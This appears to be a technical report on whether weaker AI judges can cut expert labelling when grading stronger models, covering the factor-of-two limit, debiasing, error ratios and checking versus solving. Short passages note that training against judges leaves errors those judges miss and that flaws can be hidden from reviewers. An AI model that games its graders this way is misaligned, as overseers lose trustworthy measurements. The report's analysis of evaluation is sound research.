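# Can a Weaker AI Judge Grade a Stronger Model? Easier Checking, Tools and Privileged Information as Ways Past the Limit on Label Savings

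## The limit on label savings and the assumption behind it

An evaluation of an AI model measures how often the model succeeds at some kind of task. If the tasks have short, fixed answers, a simple program can grade the outputs. Otherwise, someone has to read each output and decide whether it is right, and for hard technical work that person has to be an expert, whose time is scarce and expensive. Developers and researchers therefore use a second language model for much of the grading, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

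Suppose a new model has answered 10,000 engineering questions. Experts can mark 300 of the answers, and an older, somewhat weaker model can mark all 10,000 in an afternoon. The developer wants to know what share of the new model's answers are correct, and how many expert marks the older model's marks can replace.

The older model here is the judge and the new one is the evaluated model. The expert's mark on an answer, correct or incorrect, is a ground-truth label, and the judge's mark on the same answer is a verdict. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe the whole situation with three numbers:

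- the score b, the share of answers that are correct according to the labels;
- the true positive rate p, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts;
- the true negative rate q, the share of incorrect answers that the judge rejects.

The agreement AG, the share of answers on which verdict and label match, follows from these:

AG = b·p + (1 − b)·q

In the example, let b be 80%, p 85% and q 60%. Out of 10,000 answers, the judge accepts 6,800 of the 8,000 correct ones and rejects 1,200 of the 2,000 incorrect ones. Its verdicts are right on 8,000 answers, so the agreement is 80%.

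### Correcting the judge with a small labelled sample

The cheapest option is to report the judge's average verdict and skip the experts. In the example, the judge accepts 6,800 correct answers and 800 incorrect ones, so the developer would report 76% accuracy when the true figure is 80%. Collecting more verdicts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the error, which is zero only when false acceptances and false rejections are equal in number.

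The error also varies between evaluated models, which distorts rankings. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the key to grade the ten best models on a public leaderboard, the resulting ranking was badly out of order. They also prove that a judge with agreement r can misstate a score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 90% agreement, only models more than 20 points apart are sure to be ranked correctly, and the best models usually differ by a few points at most.

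Debiasing deals with this by using the labelled sample to measure the judge's average error and then subtracting it. The standard method, prediction-powered inference, adds two averages:

estimate = (average verdict on the unlabelled answers) + (average of label minus verdict on the labelled answers)

In the example, the first term, the average verdict, is about 0.76. The second term is about 0.04, because the labels average that much higher than the verdicts on the 300 labelled answers. The sum is about 0.80. This estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, because the second term cancels, on average, any error the verdicts introduce into the first.

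An estimate that is right on average is of little use if it varies widely from sample to sample. In the example, the standard error (the typical chance error) is 2.3 percentage points with 300 labels and no judge. With the correction just described, it is 2.6 points, so the developer would have got a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge's verdicts. The error is larger because the judge and the experts disagree on a fifth of the answers, and each disagreement in the small sample counts as plus or minus one in the correction.

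The remedy is to give the judge less weight. The same estimator with an adjustable weight λ reads:

estimate = (average label) + λ × (average verdict on the unlabelled answers − average verdict on the labelled answers)

In this form, the judge's verdicts help correct the experts' average for chance differences in the sample. That average is already an unbiased estimate, but the 300 randomly chosen answers may happen to be better or worse than the rest. If the judge accepts noticeably more of the labelled answers than of the others, the labelled ones are probably better than the rest, and the estimate should come down a little. Setting λ to zero ignores the judge, and setting it to one restores the first formula. The best value depends on how closely the verdicts correlate with the labels. In the example it is about 0.4, which reduces the chance error to 2.1 points.

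So the gain depends on the correlation ρ between verdict and label. Verdicts can remove only that part of the luck of the draw which they track, and that part is ρ², the square of the correlation. The variance that remains is 1 − ρ² of what it was. Dorner and colleagues express the gain as a sample efficiency factor τ, the number of times more labels the developer would need to reach the same precision without the judge, and they show that

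τ ≤ 1/(1 − ρ²)

with equality in the limit of unlimited verdicts. In the example ρ² is 0.18 and τ is about 1.2. Ten thousand verdicts make 300 expert labels do the work of roughly 360.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same relation into a planning rule. If a study would need 200 expert ratings without a judge, adding 2,000 AI ratings from a judge with a ρ² of 0.70 reduces that number to 65. The study would still need at least 60 expert ratings, however many AI ratings it added. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive a matching result for comparisons between two machine-translation systems. They show that the share of human annotation saved is about the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. In their resampling tests, this figure closely tracked the actual savings.

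Dorner and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no labels and verdicts on randomly chosen answers, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the one with the best λ, so a cleverer unbiased formula can't get more out of the same verdicts. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for large samples using a different argument. They also find that an older method from epidemiology, which estimates p and q and uses them to infer the score, does worse.

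### The factor-of-two limit

Everything now turns on how large ρ² can be. The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues answers this for a judge whose verdicts are no more accurate than the evaluated model's answers:

If 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5, and therefore τ ≤ 2.

At best the judge halves the number of expert labels, and no quantity of verdicts changes that.

The proof fixes AG and b and finds the q that maximizes ρ². The maximum is always at one of two extremes, where the judge accepts every incorrect answer or rejects every one. If the judge accepts them all, ρ² is at most 1/9. The value is higher when the judge rejects them all, and it rises towards 1/2 as AG approaches b and b approaches 100%.

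Counting mistakes shows where the one half comes from. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, a judge with 90% agreement makes 100 mistakes, and it matters which answers it misjudges.

| Judge | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted | Agreement | Highest possible τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 100 | 90% | 1 |
| Approves nine in ten at random | 90 | 90 | 82% | 1 |
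| Errs equally often each way | 50 | 50 | 90% | 1.25 |
| Rejects every incorrect answer | 100 | 0 | 90% | 1.8 |

Of the ways a judge could make 100 mistakes, the one in the bottom row leaves the least uncertainty. All 800 answers it accepts are correct, and half of the 200 it rejects are also correct. The remaining uncertainty is therefore all in the rejected answers, and it is a little over half of what the developer started with. For a model with score b, the ceiling on label savings is 2b, which approaches two only when the model is almost always right.

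The second row illustrates another result in the same paper. A judge that approves answers at random, at a rate equal to the model's true score, has zero bias and 82% agreement but saves no labels. The developer cannot know that the bias is zero without measuring it, which takes as many labels as measuring the score directly.

The top row is the most useful for understanding the theorem. A judge that approves every answer unread agrees with the experts exactly as often as the evaluated model is right, so its agreement is b. The condition AG ≤ b therefore describes a judge whose verdicts are correct no more often than if it had approved everything, which makes the limit much less surprising. An agreement figure is also hard to interpret without the evaluated model's accuracy. Agreement of 90% is impressive when the model scores 60%, but when the model scores 93%, approving every answer would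 do better. As models improve, judges need higher agreement to beat this baseline.

But this comparison only counts matches, and a judge can tie with the rubber stamp and still be worth having, as the one in the bottom row does. Dorner and colleagues suggest reporting the average of p and q instead, which is 50% for any rubber stamp. Unlike plain agreement, a given average above 50% guarantees a minimum saving.

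The theorem covers judges that answer yes or no. For judges that report a probability, a similar limit of two is proved for the prediction-powered estimator, but not for every possible estimator. The theorem also assumes that the experts label a random sample, and choosing which answers to label could save more. Someone who knew that all 800 accepted answers in the bottom row were correct could use every label on the 200 rejected ones, and each label would then be as useful as nine spread at random. In practice nobody knows this beforehand, and even a few bad answers among the accepted ones would spoil the estimate.

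In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested such designs on collections of human judgments. They sorted answers into ten bins by the judge's score and sampled each bin in proportion to its size. Correcting the estimate with the scores then reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00 to 5.27%, so choosing answers by score and correcting by score mostly use the same information. Shifting labels towards the uncertain bins helped more in some collections but did harm in others, where the human marks varied even when the judge's scores were confident. The theorem does not cover selective labelling, but these mixed results make it risky to rely on selective labelling to save labels.

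### Experiments on models of 2023 and 2024

Dorner and colleagues checked how close real judges come to the limit. On MMLU, they used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to judge six models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to Llama 2 7B. Each judge answered the questions itself, and an evaluated model's answer counted as correct if it matched the judge's. They then computed ρ² and the highest possible τ from these verdicts and the true answers.

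The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when the strong judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much smaller and weaker model. That fits the theorem, because the judges' agreement was then far higher than Llama 2 7B's score and the condition no longer held. But the factor stayed below two even when GPT-4 graded the moderately weaker Llama 3 70B, which shows that a judge can be stronger than the model it grades and still not save many labels.

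Results on two other benchmarks were similar. MT-Bench tests chatbots by asking experts which of two replies is better. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, τ came close to two for some of the six evaluated models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, τ stayed below two even when the strongest model in the comparison judged the weakest.

The paper also tests two ways to loosen the limit. In the first, Llama 3.1 405B reported the probability it gave to each MMLU answer instead of a verdict. This raised τ throughout, to slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, but not above two for the strongest models. The second split MMLU into its 57 subjects, in case a judge that is weaker overall is stronger in some of them. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, τ did not exceed two in any subject. When those models judged GPT-4 instead, τ exceeded two in six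 subjects with one judge and in one subject with the other.

Earlier work on debiasing fits the pattern. In the paper's survey of that work, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

All of these models are now old, so their values of τ are a poor guide to current models, but the theorem still applies. A more important limitation is the design of the MMLU and TruthfulQA experiments. The judges re-solved each question and compared their own answer with the one they were grading, so they could not benefit when an answer was easier to check than to find. The experiments are good evidence about judges without an advantage in checking, but they don't show how much such an advantage would help.

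### The assumption that judging is as hard as doing

The theorem compares two measured rates, AG and b, and does not involve difficulty. Difficulty becomes relevant when Dorner and colleagues apply the theorem to frontier models, the most capable ones at the time. They infer that AG is no higher than b from the new model being more capable than the judge. To make this inference, they restrict themselves to tasks where performing and judging are about equally hard, because the two rates are comparable as measures of ability only on such tasks.

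The paper's discussion section identifies two kinds of task on which the savings can exceed a factor of two even at the frontier. These are tasks that are much easier to evaluate than to perform, and tasks with abundant data for training a specialised evaluator. An extension of the theorem covers a judge that errs less often than the evaluated model. In that case, the limit on savings rises as the judge makes fewer errors.

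Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that many developers now prefer a judge with extra training on judging data to a prompted frontier model, because the trained judge performs better at a smaller size. This suggests that judging skill can improve separately from general ability, although a judge that beats other judges can still score lower than the model it evaluates.

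The theorem assumes that the judge's verdicts are less accurate than the evaluated model's answers. Discussions of the limit often confuse this assumption with the claim that the judge is the weaker solver, which the theorem does not require. A weaker solver is one that would score lower than the evaluated model on the same test.

On yes-or-no questions, a judge that grades by re-solving each question agrees with the correct grades exactly as often as it solves the questions correctly. Suppose the judge can solve 80% of the questions and the evaluated model 85%, and that both fail on the same 10%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so the judge accepts the model's answer whenever both are wrong. The judge's agreement is therefore 80%, and the label-savings factor τ is at most about 1.05. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the evaluated model were right on every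 question the judge gets right, the ceiling on τ would be 1.125 at any accuracy above one half.

Suppose the same two models, with the same scores, are given questions with open-ended numerical answers, where two wrong answers almost never match. The judge still compares the evaluated model's answer with its own. On the 10% of questions that both models get wrong, their answers now differ, so the judge correctly rejects the evaluated model's answer even though its own is also wrong. Its agreement rises to 90%, above the evaluated model's 85%, and the ceiling on τ rises to about 2.1. The judge is still the weaker solver and has not become better at checking. The gain is smaller if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

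Conversely, a judge that could solve every question in the set saves no labels if it accepts any answer that looks competent, because it then agrees with the true labels only as often as a judge that accepts every answer.

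## How accurate the judge has to be

A judge escapes the factor-of-two limit only by making fewer mistakes than the model it grades. The error ratio ε measures that advantage. It is the judge's error rate divided by the evaluated model's:

ε = (1 − AG) / (1 − b)

If a model gets 10% of its tasks wrong and the judge gives a wrong verdict on 5% of the outputs, the ratio is one half. Dorner and colleagues extend their theorem to all ratios up to one. If b and AG are both at least 0.5, then

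τ ≤ 2/ε

Setting ε = 1 gives the original limit. A judge with half the model's errors can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most a factor of four, and a tenfold reduction requires a judge with at most one fifth of the model's errors.

The bound is only an upper limit on savings, and it is loose for yes-or-no verdicts. A yes-or-no judge sorts the outputs into two piles, accepted and rejected, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the mix of correct and incorrect outputs within each pile. A pile with c correct and w incorrect outputs contributes c·w/(c + w) to the remaining variance, so a pile that is all correct or all incorrect contributes nothing. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, then without a judge they form a single pile, which contributes 90. The best possible τ is 90 divided by the sum of the two piles' contributions.

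Suppose the judge makes ten mistakes, a tenth as many as the model. As before, they do the least harm if all are wrong rejections. The accepted pile then holds only correct outputs, the rejected pile holds 100 incorrect and 10 correct outputs and contributes 9.1, and τ is 9.9. The same calculation with other numbers gives an exact ceiling on τ of b(1 + 1/ε) for yes-or-no verdicts when b is at least 0.5. A tenfold saving at a score of 90% therefore requires a judge with about a tenth of the model's errors, rather than a fifth. The published bound is looser because its proof also covers judges that report probabilities.

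### From error rates to savings

The actual saving depends on p and q separately. Dorner and colleagues give a formula for the squared correlation that simplifies to

ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (E(1 − E)), with E = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q)

Here E is the share of outputs the judge accepts. The term p + q − 1 is the rate at which the judge accepts correct outputs minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones, so it is zero for a judge that can't tell them apart. The table applies the formula to five cases, assuming unlimited verdicts, so τ = 1/(1 − ρ²).

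| Score b | p | q | Agreement | Bound 2/ε | Actual τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 4 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 20 | 9.7 |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 2 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 99% | 60% | 95% | 4.1 | 1.95 |

In the first three rows, the model stays the same and the judge improves. Halving the judge's error rate from 10% to 5% adds less than one to τ. Most of the gain comes from the last improvement, because τ is roughly proportional to 1/ε once the judge is accurate.

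The fourth row uses the same excellent judge as the third, but the model being graded is better, and the saving falls from almost tenfold to less than twofold. Only 10 of 1,000 outputs are now incorrect. The judge catches nearly all of them, but it also rejects 1% of the 990 correct outputs, or about ten, so about half of its rejections are wrong. Similarly, an accurate screening test for a rare disease can produce as many false positives as true ones.

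So a judge that is good enough for this year's model may not be good enough for next year's, even if its error rates stay the same. The next table gives the accuracy that a judge with equal p and q needs for a given saving.

| Score b | For τ = 2 | For τ = 5 | For τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 89.0% | 96.4% | 98.3% |
| 90% | 92.9% | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.75% | 99.89% |

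Measuring a score of 99% to within a given number of percentage points takes far fewer labels than measuring a score of 90%, so there are fewer labels to save. But if the developer wants to know the failure rate to within a given fraction of itself, a score of 99% takes about eleven times as many labels as a score of 90%.

A saving of two is also the break-even point for a different method of correction. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the older epidemiological method, which infers the score from p and q, and ask when it beats an evaluation that uses the same number of human labels and no judge. With large samples, their condition is equivalent to τ ≥ 2 in this report's notation. A judge below that level can still help a little through the prediction-powered estimator with a well-chosen weight, but under the older method it makes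 the estimate worse than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues measured seven judges against votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, and none met the condition at any score. On AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot replies, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

### Why missed errors cost so much

The judge in the last row of the first table makes half as many mistakes as the model, so it meets the requirement for beating the factor-of-two limit. However, it reduces the number of labels needed by slightly less than a factor of two. It marks 99% of correct outputs as correct, but also 40% of incorrect ones.

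The 40 errors the judge misses account for more than four fifths of the remaining variance. The accepted pile holds 891 correct outputs and these 40 incorrect ones, and contributes 38.3. The rejected pile holds 60 incorrect and 9 correct outputs and contributes 7.8. Together they leave 46.1 of the original 90. Nothing distinguishes a missed error from the hundreds of correct outputs in the accepted pile, so it leaves almost as much uncertainty as it would without a judge.

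Wrong rejections also reduce the label savings, though somewhat less. They add correct outputs to the small rejected group, which already includes many incorrect ones, and the debiasing step can use the labels to treat a rejection as inconclusive evidence of an error. If all 49 of this judge's mistakes were wrong rejections, τ would be 2.7.

Agreement can be high even when q is low, because it weights each error rate by how common that kind of output is. If the judge caught every incorrect output and kept its p of 99%, its agreement would rise only from 95% to 99%, while τ would rise from 1.95 to 10.9. Recognizing correct answers better can't make up for a low q. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² never exceeds the smaller of p and q for a judge that does no worse than chance. With q at 60%, τ is at most 2.5, even if the judge never rejects a correct answer.

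Balanced accuracy, the mean of p and q, gives both kinds of output equal weight. For this judge it is 79.5%, against 95% for the judge in the second row, although their agreement is almost the same. Writing BA for balanced accuracy, Dorner and colleagues prove two bounds for any judge with BA of at least one half:

4b(1 − b)(2·BA − 1)² ≤ ρ² ≤ 2·BA − 1

For the judge with the low q, these bounds put τ between 1.14 and 2.4. In the paper's experiments, the actual values were much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one. The lower bound also depends on the score b, and it weakens quickly as b approaches 100%. At b = 99%, a balanced accuracy of 99% guarantees only that τ is at least 1.04. Balanced accuracy is more informative than agreement, but a developer still needs to know roughly how good the evaluated model is.

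*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the measure for choosing a judge whose uncorrected verdicts will be used to compare models. The difference such a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by p + q − 1, provided its error rates are the same for both. The judge with p = 99% and q = 60% would measure a true gap of 10 points as 5.9. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

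However, balanced accuracy can favour the judge that saves fewer labels, as an example from Collot and colleagues shows. Of 1,000 outputs, 200 show the target behaviour. Judge A correctly flags 50 of them and wrongly flags 20 other outputs. Judge B correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags none. Collot and colleagues count A as the better judge because its balanced accuracy is 61%, against 60% for B. But the formula for ρ² gives a τ of 1.14 for A and 1.20 for B. Neither saves many labels, and anyone who has the labels to estimate p and q can compute ρ² directly and use it to choose between judges.

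### Hard benchmarks

All of this assumes that the model gets at least half of its tasks right. It may not on a new and difficult benchmark, and then the original theorem doesn't apply, because it requires AG to be at least 0.5 but no higher than b, which is now below 0.5.

The missing case follows from swapping the names of the two labels. Call every correct output "incorrect" and every incorrect output "correct", in the experts' labels and in the judge's verdicts alike. Wherever label and verdict matched before, they still match, so AG and ρ² do not change. The score, however, becomes 1 − b, which is now above one half, and the theorem applies to it. For b below 0.5, therefore:

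If 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ 1 − b, then τ ≤ 2.

If the model solves 20% of the tasks, a judge that marks every answer incorrect without reading it has 80% agreement. A judge with 70% agreement looks far more reliable than the model, but the limit still applies to it. Savings above a factor of two are possible only if the judge has higher agreement than both constant verdicts, "always correct" and "always incorrect".

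The same swap changes the error ratio. On a hard benchmark, the judge's error rate should be divided by b, the share of correct outputs, because correct outputs are now rarer than incorrect ones. With b at 20% and agreement at 95%, the ratio is one quarter, which gives a bound of 8. With p and q both at 95%, the actual τ is 3.7. Dividing by the model's error rate of 80% would wrongly give a ratio of one sixteenth and a bound of 32.

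When few outputs are correct, the most damaging mistake also changes, and a judge that rejects correct answers loses most of the saving. At a score of 10%, a judge with p = 60% and q = 99% has a τ of 1.95, the mirror image of the earlier case. This matters for problems at the edge of the judge's ability, where it may fail to follow an unfamiliar solution and reject it even though it is correct.

The judge needs the least accuracy when the model it grades scores near 50%. Always answering "correct" or always answering "incorrect" does poorly there, and a judge with p and q of about 85% is enough to reach a factor of two in label savings. AI judging therefore suits a benchmark best while models score around 50% on it, and less well as their scores approach 100%.

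### Limited verdicts and comparisons between models

The values of τ so far assume an unlimited supply of verdicts. Verdicts are cheap, but the tasks themselves may be scarce, and a benchmark with 1,000 tasks gives the judge 1,000 outputs to grade unless the model answers each task several times. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of labels that a judge-assisted evaluation is worth. With n labelled outputs out of N in total,

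effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

A small N reduces the factor most for good judges. For the judge with p and q of 99% and a model scoring 90%, the factor is 9.7 with unlimited outputs and 7.7 with 300 labels among 10,000 outputs. It falls to 5.2 with 100 labels among 1,000 outputs, and to 2.7 with 300 among 1,000. For the judge with p and q of 90%, the factor is almost the same with 10,000 outputs as with an unlimited number, because it was already low.

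Arawjo also simulated how much corrected judge scores help in common statistical tests. The average gain was about 1.6-fold at a ρ² of 0.4 and about 2.3-fold at 0.6. He recommends aiming for at least 0.4 and discarding judges below 0.2, because their benefit is too small to rely on. By that standard, the 90% judge in the first row of the table, with a ρ² of 0.39, is just about worth using.

Developers often care more about whether a new version of a model beats the old one than about its score. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) calculates the label savings when both versions attempt the same tasks and the goal is to estimate the difference between them. Two versions of an agent succeed and fail on largely the same tasks, so there is less difference for the judge to detect. But the judge's errors may cancel if a task whose outputs are hard to judge misleads it in the same way both times.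 The net effect on the savings depends on the ratio (1 − r)/(1 − s), where r is the correlation between the two versions' outcomes and s is the correlation between the judge's errors on them.

When the two versions have similar scores and the judge errs at similar rates on both, this ratio multiplies τ − 1. If r is 0.8 and the judge's errors on the two versions are independent, the ratio is one fifth, and a judge with a τ of 9.7 for a single score has a τ of about 2.7 for the comparison. If the errors are also correlated at 0.8, the τ for the comparison is 9.7 again. A judge that grades single outputs accurately may therefore save few labels when comparing two similar models.

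### Labels needed to show that a judge is this good

Researchers can't plan on any of these savings until they have measured the judge's accuracy, which takes expert labels. Kim notes that the sample-size formula needs a value of ρ² from a pilot study, and that researchers rarely justify the size of the samples they use to validate their judges.

The most favourable result is a sample without a single disagreement. If the judge matches the experts on all of n randomly chosen outputs, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. With 300 labels the bound is about 1%. For a model that scores 90%, this is one tenth of the model's error rate, and the judge's τ is then at least about 9, however its mistakes are distributed. For a model that scores 99%, the same clean sample shows almost nothing. The bound of 1% only equals the model's own error rate, and a judge that accepted everything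 would pass the test in about 5% of samples, namely those that happen to contain no incorrect output. Showing that a judge has at most a fraction ε of the model's errors takes roughly

3 / (ε(1 − b))

labels with no disagreement. For a tenth of the errors, that is 300 labels at a score of 90% and 3,000 at 99%.

Even a very good judge will often fail this test. A judge with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of grading 300 outputs without a mistake, and a single mistake raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. To be fairly sure of passing, a judge needs a true error rate several times lower than the standard it is meant to meet.

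Estimating q on its own is harder still, because only incorrect outputs provide evidence about it. In 300 random outputs from a model that scores 90%, about 30 are incorrect. If the judge catches all 30, its rate of missed errors could still be as high as 9.5%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 incorrect outputs, which means labeling about 3,000 random ones. Lee and colleagues propose collecting a small pilot sample of correct and incorrect outputs, then dividing the remaining labels between the two groups according to which error rate contributes more uncertainty. The extra incorrect outputs could come from older models, which make more mistakes.

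This shortcut works only if the judge has the same error rates on the old and new models' outputs. Lee and colleagues assume that p and q stay fixed when the share of correct answers changes, and show that, under this assumption, the older correction method remains unbiased but prediction-powered inference does not. Dorner and colleagues would instead estimate the judge's bias separately for each model. That seems right for frontier models, because a stronger model's remaining errors are probably harder to spot than a weaker model's. A q measured on old outputs would then be too high.

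If p and q were known exactly and verdicts were unlimited, the developer could calculate the score as (E + q − 1)/(p + q − 1) without any new labels. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, certifying that a model's failure rate is below a threshold. They call the difference in performance between a test with known error rates and one with estimated rates the "Oracle Gap". In their experiments, every practical method, including prediction-powered inference, performed worse than the test with known rates.

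This puts a practical limit on very large savings. Suppose an evaluation would need 300 labels without a judge, and the judge offers a tenfold saving. Thirty labels are then enough to estimate the score, but too few to show that the judge is that good. Only about three of the 30 labeled outputs would be incorrect, and a judge that misses 40% of errors would still catch all three about one time in five. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on the 30 outputs, the upper bound on its error rate is 9.5%, barely below the model's own 10%.

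The debiased estimate is still right on average, but when the labelled sample contains no disagreements, the standard calculation of its margin of error treats the judge as perfect and gives far too narrow an interval. To guard against this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented outputs to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects. He also advises labelling at least 30 outputs for each model or condition. Both he and Feng and colleagues insist on choosing and tuning the judge on separate data, because a judge whose prompt was adjusted to agree with the labelled sample will look more accurate on that sample than it is elsewhere.

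## Why some answers are easier to check than to find

A judge can save more than half of the expert labels only if it makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. This is hard for a weaker model, but realistic on some tasks, because the written solution contains everything needed to tell whether it is right.

### Short certificates

Sudoku is the standard example. Checking a finished grid means confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits one to nine and that the original clues are unchanged. Solving the puzzle takes a search. With 50 empty cells, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to fill the grid. A good solver rules out nearly all of them early but still has to try and abandon many partial solutions.

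The gap is far wider for factoring. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the two factors is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes only one multiplication, which can be done in a split second.

Computer scientists call a solution of this kind a certificate. The class NP contains, roughly, the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, even if nobody knows a quick way to find one. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Any checker can be used to find a solution by testing candidates until one passes. The gap between checking and finding is therefore the work of searching, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes it. The open question of P versus NP is whether a cleverer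 method can always avoid that search.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested whether a language model can learn to check answers without learning to find them. They used a classic NP problem, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of valid and invalid round trips. On new networks, it scored the valid trip higher 99.3% of the time, yet it could not produce a single valid trip itself. A model can therefore be a good checker on problems it can't solve at all. But picking the better of two answers is easier than grading one answer alone, so the 99.3% should not be read as an agreement rate.

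Whether there is a certificate depends on the exact task. If the task is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, a judge can check an answer by looking along the rows, columns and diagonals. If the task is to say how many such placements exist, the answer is 92, and the judge has to count the placements again to check it. *Rethinking Verifiability* makes the same point about competition mathematics with short final answers, where checking without the answer key is almost as hard as solving because a checker mostly needs the derivation.

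### Claims about every case

Certificates settle claims that something exists. If someone claims to have a delivery route shorter than 500 kilometres, we can check by adding up the distances. But the route is no evidence that no shorter one exists, because that claim is about all the other routes. "This program is never insecure" and "this plan has no better alternative" are claims of the same type. One counterexample refutes them, but no number of successful cases confirms them. If a program fails on one input in a million, a test suite of 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. Confirming the claim for every input takes a proof.

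A recent result in algebra was much easier to check than to find. The Jacobian conjecture said that every polynomial map of a certain kind can be reversed by another polynomial map. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable. The formula fits in a single social media post, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that checking it takes a brief calculation, which includes confirming that three different inputs give the same output. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it, because more than a thousand equations have to hold at once. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*,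 confirmed it with proof-checking software, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. If the conjecture had been true, no list of reversible maps could have proved it. The two-dimensional case is still open.

Many AI evaluation tasks involve a claim about every case. A correct bug fix, for example, has to work on all inputs. A judge that grades such tasks by looking for flaws will tend to err by accepting wrong outputs, since it is right to reject an output when it finds a real counterexample, but the output may still be wrong when it finds none. Such a judge has a high p and possibly a low q, a combination that saves few labels when the evaluated model scores well.

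### Is checking easier in general?

Some alignment researchers treat it as a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Jan Leike argues for this in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. For example, people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a second model points out a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it.

The halting problem is a counterexample to the principle that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide whether every program stops. The familiar examples mislead because they come from NP, which by definition contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they support the principle only for cases where checking is already easy.

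One good reply is that the person who ordered the work can reject it. Someone who asks for a program that stops can refuse any program that doesn't obviously do so, and ask for a simpler one or a proof. Similarly, a 2,000-digit product of two primes is easy to produce and very hard to recognize, but whoever produced it knows the two factors and can provide them.

This reply works better for delegating work than for measuring a score. A judge has to grade whatever the evaluated model wrote. If the judge rejects a correct program because it can't follow the code, the verdict is wrong and p falls. The developer could announce in advance that only answers with a checkable argument will count, but the evaluation would then measure a somewhat different ability.

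The dispute is also about adversaries. The halting problem is hard because the checker has to handle every program, including programs written to defeat it. A comment on the essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* makes the related point that someone producing an answer can stay within what they understand, while a checker may have to deal with "all sorts of crazy inputs". A reviewer also has to check all of a large program, because someone hiding a flaw in it needs only one good hiding place.

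Leike's proposal partly answers this. If a second model reports a specific security hole, a working attack proves that it exists. If the second model reports nothing, the program may still be insecure. That is a serious problem for someone about to run the program, but less so for someone estimating a score, because the labelled sample shows how often flaws go undetected and the judge only has to catch most of them.

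An evaluated model usually isn't trying to fool the judge, but training can have a similar effect if it rewarded outputs that satisfied similar judges, because the remaining errors tend to be ones those judges miss. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that, for coding agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one. Every automatic check only approximates what the user wants, and training against the check widens the difference. This argument is about checks used as training rewards, so it applies less directly to a judge used only for measurement.

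*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* extends the sceptical case to household goods, claiming that most are worse than they could be in ways buyers don't notice. Its author disagrees with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who, on the author's reading, thinks checking is generally easy. In the discussion below the essay, the author adds that shoppers can't check whether a fridge is the best one for them because they can't write down what "best" means. The obvious reply is that this only shows that checking is hard, and that noticing what is wrong with a fridge is still easier than designing a better one.

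The reply is fair, but the general principle compares how well the same person or model checks and solves. Label savings depend on the error ratio, which compares the judge's checking with the evaluated model's solving. For example, a judge that can solve 40% of the tasks and grades 80% of the outputs correctly is much better at checking than at solving, but the factor-of-two limit still applies if the evaluated model scores 90%.

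### From sudoku to diets

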